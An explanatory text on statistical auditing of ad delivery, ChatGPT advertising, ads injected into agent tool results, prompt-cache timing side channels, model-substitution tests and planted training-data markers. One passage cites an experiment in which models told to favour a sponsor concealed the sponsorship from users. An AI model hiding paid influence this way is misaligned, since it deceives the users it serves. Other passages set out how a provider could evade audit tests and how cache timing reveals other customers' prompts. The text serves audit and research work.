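Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, used the same idea to study race. They paired for-profit college ads with ads for public colleges that had similar online programmes and were also not very selective. The student bodies differed widely in racial makeup, with Black students making up 79% at Strayer University and 7% at Colorado State University.

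When the ads used neutral pictures of logos or campuses, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher proportion of Black users in all six comparisons, and the difference was significant in five. In one comparison, between Strayer and Colorado State, the gap was 7 percentage points with neutral pictures and 11 with pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which showed a Black person for Strayer and a white person for Colorado State. The larger gap has two causes: the colleges chose the faces, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, chose who saw the ads.

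Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta's delivery system discriminates by race. Their experiment shows that the system responded to something connected with the colleges, but it doesn't show which information the system used. The researchers acknowledge that family ties to former students and familiarity with a college's name could also affect delivery. They tried to reduce these influences by choosing non-elite colleges and a large random audience away from the campuses.

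### Testing a system designed to reduce skew

After a settlement with the US Department of Justice in 2022, Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System to make the audience for housing ads more balanced. The system compares each group's share of an ad's showings with its share of all ads shown to the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each receive half of all ads but one ad's showings go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½(10% + 10%) = 10%.

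Meta's auction multiplies an advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will take the desired action, then adds a score for the ad's quality. The new system raises or lowers the bid to bring the proportions closer together.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a way for outsiders to switch this system on. They ran two copies of the same non-housing ad and labelled one as a housing ad. The copies went to separate random audiences so that they would not compete with each other. They ran each combination of six ads and two traits three times, for a total of 36 pairs.

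All 18 pairs that measured race had a variance above 10% without the housing label. With the label, all 18 were below 10%, and 15 were below 5%. The variance for gender had less room to improve, since 15 of the 18 pairs were already below 5% without the label.

Because the copies differed only in the label, this is much more specific evidence than a comparison of two colleges. But it shows only the effect of the label, and Imana and colleagues had to infer from public statements that the label switches on the Variance Reduction System. They also could not see the target proportions, so they estimated them from the average audience of the labelled ads, which makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. The audience for a hair product ad was 60–65% Black without a label and 43–44% Black with the housing label. This shift does not depend on the estimate.

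The label also reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less. The settlement allows this because it counts showings rather than people. An ad that reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times would count as perfectly balanced.

Imana and colleagues also tried dividing the budget equally between four groups defined by race and gender. For the same money, this usually reached more people from every group than Meta's system did, so the higher cost seems to come from Meta's design, not from the goal of balance.

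Meta also uses the system for job and credit ads, although the settlement does not require it to. When the hair product ad was labeled as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, closer to the result with no label than to the result with the housing label. An outsider cannot tell whether Meta set a looser target for these ads or the system worked less well on them.

### When an A/B test compares different audiences

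Advertisers often use a platform's own tools to compare two ads. Meta's A/B tests randomly assign each user to be eligible for ad A or ad B, but Meta's delivery system still selects which eligible users see the ad. It may show the two ads to different kinds of people, which marketing researchers call divergent delivery.

For example, suppose 4% of women and 2% of men would click on whichever ad they saw. If the audience for A is 80% women and the audience for B is 20% women, then 3.6% of people who see A will click on it, compared with 2.4% for B. Ad A seems 50% more effective, even though nobody would have responded differently to the other ad.

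The size of the problem was unclear until *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack. They compared the tests' audiences on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise each user for ad targeting. If the audiences had been chosen at random, about 5% of these comparisons would have been significant at the 0.05 level, but 25% were. In 22% of comparisons, the averages differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

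Meta's Lift tests avoid the problem by comparing an ad with no ad. Users in the control group go through the same auction, and Meta removes the ad just before it would have appeared. In 3,204 of these tests, 5% of the comparisons were significant, the rate expected by chance.

Researchers disagree about how well an advertiser can make the audiences in an A/B test comparable. According to Burtch and colleagues, Braun and Schwartz warned in 2025 that experimenters should not expect Meta to assign users to ads at random and have limited control over who sees each ad. Burtch and colleagues reply that eligibility is random and that careful settings can make the audiences similar. They found no sign of imbalance in tests whose two campaigns had the same goal, targeting, budget, bidding strategy and placement. But only three tests in their main sample and 17 from a longer period met their strictest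 criteria, and they do not claim that these settings always prevent imbalance.

*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on how comments below an advertisement affect behaviour, followed similar advice. The researchers gave each version the same budget, launched all versions together and tried to show each person the ad only once. They also paid enough to reach nearly everyone in the chosen audience, which leaves the delivery system few people to choose among.

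Whether divergent delivery is a problem depends on what the experimenter wants to know. It misleads someone who wants to know how the same people respond to different messages. But an advertiser choosing between two campaigns may want to include the effect of delivery, because Meta will also choose the audience when the real campaign runs. Ali and colleagues were trying to measure delivery itself.

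### Intent and legal fault

None of these experiments shows whether a platform uses a trait directly. A system can change the racial balance of an audience without receiving anyone's race. According to Meta, its Variance Reduction System does this by giving the part that adjusts bids a numerical summary of the user and a measurement of the current balance of the ad's audience, but not the user's race or gender.

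Intent is even harder to establish. An advertiser might target an interest to exclude women. It might also target that interest for another reason, with or without knowing that fewer women share it. The ads could be the same in all three cases.

The cause may also determine who is legally responsible. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for content created by others. Datta and colleagues argued in a 2018 paper that this protection would depend on how the targeting happened.

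| Cause of the difference | Would Section 230 protect Google? |
|---|---|
| The advertiser selected a gender | Probably, because Google only supplied a neutral tool |
| Google's machine learning selected a gender | No |
| The advertiser selected keywords linked to gender | It depends on the keywords and how Google used them |
| Other advertisers outbid it for women | No, because Google still decides where each ad goes |

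AdFisher's result is consistent with every row. The paper concludes that Google and the Barrett Group apparently did not break the federal law on job advertising, mainly because that law covers only employers, employment agencies and a few similar bodies. The law on housing ads applies much more widely, so a similar result for housing could have created a legal risk for Google.

Some legal claims do not require proof of intent. Federal law bans job and housing ads in which an ordinary reader would see a preference for one group. Under the disparate impact doctrine, which Imana and colleagues apply to college ads, a significant difference in outcomes by race can be enough to shift the burden to the platform to explain and justify the difference.

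## What do such experiments show about chatbots and language model services?

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its Free and low-cost Go plans. An analyst can study these ads much as she would study ads on websites. But a chatbot also writes the text next to the ad, so she may want to know whether advertisers' money affects that text too. Because the same computers handle many customers' requests, one customer's prompt could also affect what another receives.

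### Income and ads in ChatGPT

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the first audit of these ads, in August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts, based on neighbourhood characteristics, to represent people of different incomes and races. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, fewer than three per hundred conversations.

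Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds ratio was 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income, where the odds are the probability of seeing an ad divided by the probability of not seeing one. If two accounts differ by $50,000, the odds for the richer one are about 36% as high (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36).

This calculation assumes the ratio is the same at every income level, and it is sensitive to rounding because any ratio between 0.975 and 0.985 rounds to 0.98. The table shows what this means if the poorer account sees an ad in 4% of its conversations.

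| Odds ratio per $1,000 | Odds for an account with $50,000 more | Conversations with an ad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 28% as high | 1.2% |
| 0.980 | 36% as high | 1.5% |
| 0.985 | 47% as high | 1.9% |

The audit found no significant relationship between race and ads, but Lurie and her co-authors caution that their sample was too small to draw firm conclusions about race. The large number of conversations does not help much, because race and income vary between accounts and there were only 91 accounts.

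The income result is causal only if nothing else that affects ads varied with income. Above all, the accounts need to have sent the same prompts, because wording greatly affects how often ads appear. Fisher (2026), in *What Actually Predicts a ChatGPT Ad?*, describes a marketing firm's test in which an ad appeared roughly 20% of the time for a question about how to get divorced and roughly 60% of the time for a request to recommend a lawyer. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* reports ads in 72% of responses to prompts that included phrases such as "where to buy". If the accounts from poorer neighbourhoods had asked more shopping questions, they could have received more ads even if OpenAI knew nothing about anyone's neighbourhood.

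The totals do not show whether every account sent the same prompts. They average a little over four conversations per account and prompt, but the average would be the same if some accounts had sent certain prompts far more often than others did. Communicate Online lists differences between the accounts' conversations as a possible explanation for the result, which would be hard to defend if every account had asked the same things. The cautious conclusion is that accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods received more ads, possibly because of what they asked.

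Even with identical prompts, the experiment would not show what the system was responding to. Places with different median household incomes also differ in other ways, such as which local businesses advertise there. If the experiment used the accounts' locations to represent income, its high input was location rather than income.

### What OpenAI says it uses to choose ads

OpenAI's description of how it chooses ads has changed. According to *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), the Danish edition of its February announcement, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and ad interactions. In late August, Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) gave a narrower list: the current topic, the user's general location and the type of device. OpenAI would use past activity only for people who opted in. The two descriptions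 may apply to different countries or stages of the test.

General location is on the August list, so the income gap could have arisen without OpenAI using any data on income. Competition between advertisers could also have caused it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that OpenAI uses a second-price auction weighted by relevance. Roughly, the ad with the best combination of bid and relevance wins, and the advertiser pays just enough to beat the runner-up. As with Google's ads, an outsider sees only which ad wins.

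In October, OpenAI said its ad software uses a custom language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns of the conversation (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). An analyst comparing two accounts therefore has to match their whole conversations, not just the last prompts, because earlier turns could also affect the ads.

She could test the August description by creating forty accounts with personalisation off and using twenty of them, chosen at random, for conversations about camping. A few days later, she would ask the same questions about cooking from all forty accounts. If camping ads then appeared mostly in the accounts used to discuss camping, past chats would be affecting the ads despite the setting.

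The experimenter should use new accounts for each trial instead of wiping old ones, because deleting an account's memory does not reliably reset it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave invented personal details to five commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, and then deleted everything the chatbots had stored. All five still revealed some of the details.

### Buying an ad in ChatGPT

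Advertisers can also supply information about users. In *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, Cox (2026) describes placing his own ad in ChatGPT to test the system for the technology news site 404 Media, without using anybody's personal data. He found that advertisers can upload email addresses or phone numbers and target the ChatGPT users they belong to.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises the limits that 404 Media reported. An advertiser needs a list of more than 25,000 entries to target the people on it, and can use a shorter list only to exclude people. OpenAI told 404 Media that the minimum is 25,000 matched users, which is stricter than 25,000 entries, and that advertisers cannot see who matched.

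Cox's test shows which inputs the system accepts from advertisers. An audit with simulated accounts would probably never detect this flow, because the accounts' email addresses are new and no advertiser has them on a list. But an auditor could look for it by buying her own campaign, putting a random half of her accounts' addresses on an exclusion list (which does not need 25,000 entries), and checking whether those accounts see her ad less often than the rest.

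### Why comparing free and paid accounts does not work

OpenAI says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." One way to check this is to send the same questions from Free accounts, which have ads, and Plus accounts, which do not, and compare the answers.

Comparing answers from the free and Plus plans would prove little about whether ads influence them. The answers could differ because the plans differ in other ways, such as the more powerful features that OpenAI uses to sell its paid plans. The answers could also match even if advertising had influenced them. If OpenAI trained a model to speak well of its advertisers and used that model on every plan, free and Plus users would receive the same biased answers.

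A comparison within the Free plan is better. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. The analyst could create a group of Free accounts, randomly choose half to opt out, and keep all of them below the lower message limit. Any consistent difference between the two halves' answers would be evidence that the ad setting affects them. The experiment would not show whether a company that buys ads gets more favourable answers, because its payment might affect the answers in every account.

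### Switching a campaign on and off

To test the effect of a payment, an auditor has to control the payment. She could do so as follows.

1. She finds a small company that has never advertised in ChatGPT, such as a maker of hiking boots, and sets up a campaign for it.
2. She divides the experiment into pairs of days. For each pair, she tosses a coin to decide on which day the campaign runs.
3. Every day, her simulated accounts ask the same questions about hiking boots in new conversations.
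4. She removes the ads from the saved pages, and somebody who does not know when the campaign was running counts the answers that recommend the company.
5. She applies a permutation test that swaps the two days within each pair.

The high input is the campaign and the low output is the text of the answers. All the accounts face the same campaign on the same day, so the experimental unit is the day. Asking more questions each day reduces noise but does not add units.

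The table gives invented results for six pairs of days, with 200 answers a day.

| Pair | Recommendations, campaign on | Recommendations, campaign off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 40 | 6 |
| 2 | 43 | 39 | 4 |
| 3 | 51 | 48 | 3 |
| 4 | 38 | 39 | −1 |
| 5 | 47 | 42 | 5 |
| 6 | 44 | 42 | 2 |

The company has 19 more recommendations on the days with the campaign. Six coin tosses have 64 possible outcomes. If the campaign had no effect, only the actual outcome and the one with the fourth pair reversed would give a total of 19 or more, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

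If a campaign's effect lasts beyond the day it runs, the two days in a pair will look more alike and the test will be less likely to find a difference. The auditor could use whole weeks instead and ignore the first few days after each switch. She should also include accounts that have opted out of ads. If the campaign changes the answers in those accounts too, displaying the ad cannot be the cause.

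Probably nobody has published an experiment like this. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, by Lurie and her co-authors. That audit examined which ads appeared and who received them. It found that the ads were clearly separate from the answers on the page. However, a chatbot could keep them separate and still recommend the advertiser in its answer.

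Pouryousef and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some reason to think an influence is possible. In it, models that researchers had told to favour a sponsor could conceal the sponsorship from users. This shows what a model can do when given such instructions, but OpenAI may not give them to ChatGPT.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users without access to ChatGPT's training cannot check whether OpenAI has tweaked its answers to favour a product. The on-off experiment partly answers this objection, since the auditor can detect an effect without knowing how it arises. But she can detect only effects that come and go with the campaign. If OpenAI had trained the model months earlier to favour its biggest customers, or to steer conversations towards shopping in general, the answers would show the same bias on days with and without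 the campaign. An experiment with a bootmaker's small campaign also would not reveal special treatment for a company that spends millions.

### Ads that reach the model through tools

Some ads appear in the material that a model reads before it answers. AI agents carry out tasks using outside software, which they often connect to through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A server that uses this standard sends its results to the model as text, and its operator may include paid items in them. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of ads on 579 of 101,363 open servers, or 0.57%. They obtained 6,499 ads from 226 of these servers, and only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit label.

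They then tested whether the ads depend on the query, using 171 tools on these servers. Each tool received queries on two topics. For most tools, the researchers used two queries per topic, one plain and one phrased as if from someone who wanted to buy something. They repeated every query in five rounds, 15 minutes apart. To compare two responses, they divided the number of ads that appeared in both by the number of distinct ads that appeared in either.

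Repeating a query gave an average ad overlap of 0.94. This measures the ordinary turnover of ads, as comparing two identical browsers did in Guha, Cheng and Francis's study. Changing the topic reduced the overlap by 0.42, and changing the intent alone reduced it by 0.40. The tools varied a lot, and for 45% of them the topic had no effect on the ads.

These results show that information flows from the query to the ads the model receives. Whether the ads change the answer depends on the model, which may repeat an ad, drop its label or ignore it. An analyst who runs her own server could test this by adding an ad to a random half of its results and comparing the agent's answers with and without it. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments with researcher-written ads in which a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose an item, so at least some models respond to such labels.

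### One customer's prompt and another's response time

Goguen and Meseguer originally defined noninterference between two groups of users. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of interference at 17 language model API providers.

A company can avoid repeating calculations by caching prompts, which means storing the model's calculations for one prompt and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way. Reuse makes the response start sooner but does not change how the model behaves. If customers share a cache, someone whose response starts unusually quickly can infer that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An analyst who compared only the text of the responses, and not their timing, would miss this flow.

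Gu and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that the service stores nothing about one user's prompt that affects the response time for another user's later prompt. They called the first user the victim and the second the attacker, and controlled both accounts.

1. They generated a prompt of 5,000 random letters, so that nobody else was likely to have sent anything with the same beginning.
2. The victim sent this prompt between 1 and 25 times.
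3. The attacker sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers recorded the time to the first token, which is the first word or part of a word in the response.
4. For comparison, they recorded the same time for completely new random prompts.
5. They collected 250 times of each kind, in random order.

Gu and colleagues compared the two sets with the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every length of time, this test compares the share of responses in each set that had started by then, and the test statistic is the largest gap. For example, if 80% of the responses to repeated prompts but only 10% of the responses to new ones had started within half a second, the gap at that point would be 70 percentage points. The test does not assume the times follow a bell curve. They set a very strict significance threshold of 10⁻⁸ and lowered it further when they ran several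 tests on one service.

The audit ran in September and early October 2024 and detected caching at 8 of the 17 companies. Seven of the eight shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model.

| Sharing detected | Companies |
|---|---|
| Between unrelated customers | Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI (a model that turns text into numbers), Perplexity, Replicate |
| Only within one organisation | Anthropic, OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |

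The victim sends a prompt just before the attacker only in the first condition, so recent traffic alone might have sped up the server. A further test on three of the services makes this unlikely. As Gu and colleagues shortened the beginning that the two prompts shared, the response times for repeated and new prompts became harder to tell apart, until the researchers could distinguish them no better than chance. Traffic alone would have sped up the responses regardless of how much the prompts shared.

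Anthropic and OpenAI had both published the rule that customers in one organisation share a cache for these chat models and outsiders do not, and the audit's results matched it. The audit failed to detect caching at DeepSeek because the response times showed no significant difference, even though the service's own reports confirmed that the repeated prompts were using the cache.

The test shows whether somebody recently sent a particular prompt. Reading an unknown prompt is much harder, and Gu and colleagues could not do it in practice. An attacker would have to guess the prompt piece by piece, but each guess is also cached, which changes the state the attacker is trying to measure. If the attacker repeats a guess and gets a faster response, their own first attempt might be the cause.

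Gu and colleagues used response times to infer part of a model's design. OpenAI's text-to-numbers model responded faster to a prompt that began the same way as an earlier one, even when the endings differed. In a transformer, the standard type of language model, reusing earlier work like this is possible only if the model processes each word without looking at later ones. They assumed that OpenAI's model was a transformer and concluded that it has this design, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

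The researchers reported their findings to the companies in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI stopped sharing the cache in question between customers. The table therefore describes the services as they were in autumn 2024.

### Does the service run the model it names?

A customer who pays for a particular model may also wonder whether the company is running it, since a smaller or compressed model costs less to run and its answers may look similar. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treated this as a comparison of two samples. The analyst collects responses from the service and from a copy of the model that she runs herself, then tests whether the two sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

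Their preferred statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, relies on a measure of how similar two responses are. The square of the discrepancy is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. Suppose a prompt asks for a coin toss, and two responses have similarity 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The genuine model answers "heads" 50% of the time, and the service does so 80% of the time. The average similarity is 0.5 within the genuine model's responses, 0.68 within the service's and 0.5 between them. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18. It would be zero if the distributions were the same.

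In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. They found that the responses from 11 of them had a different distribution from those of Meta's published versions.

A difference does not prove that the company swapped the model, because it may instead have compressed the model to save money, added a watermark to the text, changed a setting or made a mistake. The test also does not establish an information flow in the sense of the earlier experiments, because the analyst compares the service with a second system under her own control rather than varying an input to the service. If she cannot download the model, as with ChatGPT's, she cannot set up that second system. She can still compare the service's responses this month with last month's, but a difference would show only that something had changed.

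A company that wants to avoid detection can make the test much less sensitive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined several ways of doing this and found that tests based only on text have serious limitations. One method is to send only a random subset of requests to the cheaper model. If the service in the coin example did this for half its requests, it would answer "heads" 65% of the time. The square of the discrepancy would fall from 0.18 to 0.045, so the analyst would need many more responses to detect the substitution. A company that can recognise test prompts could avoid detection even more effectively by answering all of them with the genuine model.

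## When can a planted marker replace a control group?

Most of the experiments on ads and chatbots needed a comparison group, because the outputs they measured also occur when no information flows. An analyst can sometimes do without one by choosing an input that would almost never appear in the output by chance. Suppose a computer picks ten letters at random, "vqzkhwmtbx", and she types them into a shopping site's search box. If an ad on another website later contains those ten letters, she hardly needs a second browser for comparison to conclude that information flowed from her search to the ad.

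Computer scientists call a planted marker a nonce or a canary. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, strings of ten letters. If her search doesn't affect the ads, she could check a billion ten-letter strings in them and still have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a match. Tschantz and colleagues compare this to testing whether a bomb can destroy an island, which scientists usually do without a second island as a control.

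### Comparing one output with many

If a planted marker would appear by chance with probability p, an analyst who reports a flow whenever it appears will be wrong in a fraction p of experiments on systems without a flow, so the marker's appearance has a p-value of p. Tschantz and colleagues derive this from the permutation test.

1. List n outputs. The first is the one the analyst received after planting the marker, and the others come from occasions when nobody had planted it.
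2. Let the test statistic be 1 if the first output on the list contains the marker, and 0 otherwise. The actual list gives 1.
3. A reordered list also gives 1 only if it puts an output containing the marker in first place.
4. Each output comes first in the same number of reorderings. If c outputs contain the marker, including the analyst's own, the p-value is c/n.

If she has 1,000 outputs and only her own contains the marker, p is 0.001. If five others contain it too, p is 0.006. As the number of outputs grows, p approaches the rate at which the marker appears by chance.

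The other outputs serve as a control group, but usually nobody assigned them at random. They may come from other days or other websites, and then the calculation is only an informal guide. A random marker avoids this problem because the probability comes from the analyst's own draw. She compares the string she planted with all the strings the computer might have picked, so she needs no assumptions about how the platform usually behaves.

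### Trap streets and Google's trap for Bing

Planted markers are older than computers. Map makers add invented streets, and a rival's map that shows the same street is probably a copy. Investigators looking for a leaker give each suspect a slightly different version of a document, then see which version the newspapers quote. Varying the marker identifies the source of a leak as well as proving that one exists.

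In 2010, Google used planted markers to test Microsoft's search engine, Bing. According to Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*, Google's engineers had noticed that Bing found the right pages for strange misspellings. For example, Google corrected the spelling of "torsoraphy" and returned the Wikipedia page on tarsorrhaphy, a medical procedure. Bing listed the same page without correcting the spelling. In October, the overlap between the two engines' top ten results also rose.

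Google then made up about 100 queries that hardly anyone would type, such as "hiybbprqag". Google and Bing returned either nothing or a few poor results for them. Google wrote temporary code to put an unrelated page at the top of its own results for each query. NDTV's *Google accuses Bing of copying its search results* reports that one of these pages was a theatre seating chart. From 17 December, about 20 engineers searched for the queries at home and clicked on the top results. They used Microsoft's Internet Explorer with Suggested Sites and the Bing toolbar switched on, two features that could send data about their browsing to Microsoft. By 31 December, planted pages had started to appear on Bing, and they eventually appeared for seven to nine of the queries.

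This success rate is low, but coincidence is not a serious explanation for even seven matches in 100 queries. If Bing had chosen a page for each query independently and at random from only 1,000 candidates, the probability of seven or more matches would be less than one in 60 billion. This calculation is an illustration and not a p-value, because the reports do not describe Google choosing the pages at random.

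Microsoft did not deny the flow. Its search director told Search Engine Land that toolbar data was one of many signals Bing used to rank sites. In eWeek's *Microsoft: Google Worried About Bing*, Microsoft's Harry Shum says Bing learns from customers who willingly share their data, and his colleague Yusuf Mehdi compares Google's test to click fraud.

The test could not settle this argument. The engineers were told to click on the planted results using Microsoft's software, so Bing might have been copying Google in particular, or learning from clicks on any website. Google could have arranged for similar planted results on other websites and checked whether Bing picked those up as well. It could also have tested the route by using a different browser for a random half of the queries. A marker can replace a control group for showing that a flow exists, but finding the flow's route usually still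 requires a comparison.

### Two ads that seemed to reveal a flow

Some striking words make poor markers. In their study of Google's ads, Wills and Tatar considered it suspicious that an ad titled "LGBT for Obama" appeared on a dictionary website after they had browsed sites on LGBT topics. They also saw many New York ads after setting the location in their LinkedIn and Pandora profiles to New York City, but drew no conclusion because the city is popular anyway and they had nothing to compare the ads with.

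Tschantz and colleagues checked both against 397,361 ads from their own experiments. The last two columns of the table show why the number of ads an analyst examines also matters. The figures in those columns are calculated as if ads were independent, which real ads are not.

| Words in the ad | Ads with these words | Share | Chance of at least one in 100 ads | Chance of at least one in 1,000 ads |
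|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay", "lgbt", "lesbian" or "queer" | 30 | 0.0075% | 0.8% | 7% |
| "NYC" or "New York" | 2,028 | 0.51% | 40% | 99% |

A single New York ad would be significant at the 0.05 level if the analyst had looked at only one ad, but someone who reads hundreds should expect to see one. The LGBT ad is much better evidence, but 0.0075% makes it look more conclusive than it is. The ads in the collection did not come from Wills and Tatar's browsers, and ads about Obama were probably more common in 2012, an election year. The percentage also depends on which ads are compared. About 3.4% of American adults identified as LGBT, so if Google showed ads aimed at a particular sexual orientation in proportion to the population, 3.4% of those ads would be for LGBT people.

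An analyst also has to choose her marker before she sees the output. Any large collection of ads contains some rare ones, and she can often connect one of them to something she did earlier.

Even New York can be a usable marker if the analyst chooses the city at random. She could draw one from a list of fifty, enter it in a new profile, and rank all fifty by how far the number of ads for each exceeds its usual level. If the profile doesn't affect the ads, the city she drew has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ranking first. This holds even if New York always ranks first, because she had only a 1 in 50 chance of drawing it.

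### Did a company train its model on this text?

An author who suspects that a company trained a language model on her book has a harder problem, because she can't see how the model would have behaved without it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studies a general version of this problem, called membership inference. The task is to decide whether a given record was in a model's training data, using black-box access to the model.

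Many methods use the model's loss on a text, which is low if the model assigns a high probability to each word in turn. Training on a text lowers its loss, but a text full of common phrases has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that the methods it tested often flagged records that resembled the training data but weren't in it. A company accused in court could use such errors to discredit the auditor.

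In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that better methods would not solve this problem. To convince a judge, the author has to show that her test has a low false positive rate, which is the probability that it would flag her book if the company had trained the model without it. To estimate this rate, somebody would have to train models without the book and test them. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and retraining a large model would be far too expensive.

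Some researchers have instead run their tests on articles published after the company stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model's loss on them may be higher for that reason alone. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem, but the company's stated date may be wrong. The company may also have last collected that particular source well before the cut-off, in which case neither set of articles was in the training data.

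Testing on other texts can give a misleading false-alarm rate, even if they look just like the author's. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that hasn't been trained on the target text. Its loss on that text is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its loss on every other text is 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would falsely flag the target half the time, but the author would see no false alarms if she tried it on a thousand other texts.

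### Ranking one planted marker among 999 unused ones

The author can avoid estimating the false positive rate by making a random choice before she publishes. Suppose she generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, hides it in the code of her web pages and keeps the other 999 secret. When the model comes out, she measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest.

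| Rank of the planted string | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.001 |
| 8th | 0.008 |
| 50th | 0.05 |
| 430th | 0.43 |

If her choice had no influence on the model, the ranking would have been the same whichever string she planted. She was equally likely to pick any of the 1,000 strings, so her chance of picking one of the top eight was 8/1,000. In general, Zhang and colleagues prove that the false positive rate for a rank of k or better among N candidates is at most k/N. If strings tie, she should give the planted one the worst rank among them.

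This is the reasoning behind the permutation test, with strings in place of browsers. The 999 unused strings are the controls, so she does not need to train a second model. If the model has an unusually low loss on one string by coincidence, there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that she had planted that string. A judge would still need evidence that she fixed the list in advance and drew from it at random, so she might deposit the list with a third party before publishing.

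She can also combine weak evidence from several markers. *RepoMark* (2025) does this for code by adding up the ranks of the published versions of different files. Suppose a programmer writes ten equivalent versions of each of five files and publishes one version of each, chosen at random. No single file can give a p-value below 0.1. But if the published versions rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 1st and 2nd, the total is 9. Only 126 of the 100,000 possible combinations of ranks add up to 9 or less, so p is about 0.001.

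### Detecting markers from a model's text alone

Many companies do not let customers see the probabilities needed to calculate the loss. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) introduces a test that needs only the text a model generates. The marker is a secret set of word pairs, and small edits to the dataset make the two words in each pair appear together more often.

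1. They took 1,000 questions from each of three collections of exam questions that researchers use to grade language models.
2. They drew 250 pairs at random from common words in each collection, and used GPT-5 to edit the questions without changing their meaning.
3. They fine-tuned four models on the edited questions, which means giving an existing model some further training.
4. They asked each model 20,000 times to write a question, and measured how often words appeared together in its answers compared with the original dataset.
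5. They counted how many of the secret pairs had increased by more than a set amount, and compared this with the count for pairs they had not chosen.

Suppose 5% of all possible pairs pass the threshold. If the model has not learned from the edited questions, about 12 or 13 of the 250 secret pairs should pass. If 25 pass, p is below 0.001. As with the strings, this probability comes from the random draw.

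Huang and colleagues detected the marker in 58 of 60 runs at the 0.05 level. An earlier method that also needs only the model's text, from *Leave No TRACE* (2025), succeeded in 36. Huang and colleagues then mixed the edited questions from one collection with other text. The table gives the median p-values, and its columns show the edited questions' share of the fine-tuning data.

| Model | 100% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
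|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The two larger models still showed the marker at 0.7%, but the smaller ones did not. Huang and colleagues trained all these models themselves and did not test pretraining, the much longer first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

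*Hubble* (2025) describes pretraining experiments with inserted texts, though measuring loss requires more access than a chat window gives. In a model with 8 billion parameters, Wikipedia passages that appeared four times had a detectably lower loss, but the researchers could detect exact reproduction only for passages that appeared at least 16 times. Smaller models that received the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training no longer showed signs of memorising them by the end.

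*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) likewise found that a few copies very late in training can leave a stronger trace than many earlier copies. It also found that adding more markers can greatly increase how much a model memorises. An author who plants many markers may therefore be more likely to detect them, but her results may exaggerate how well the model remembers ordinary text.

### Filters, paraphrases and old texts

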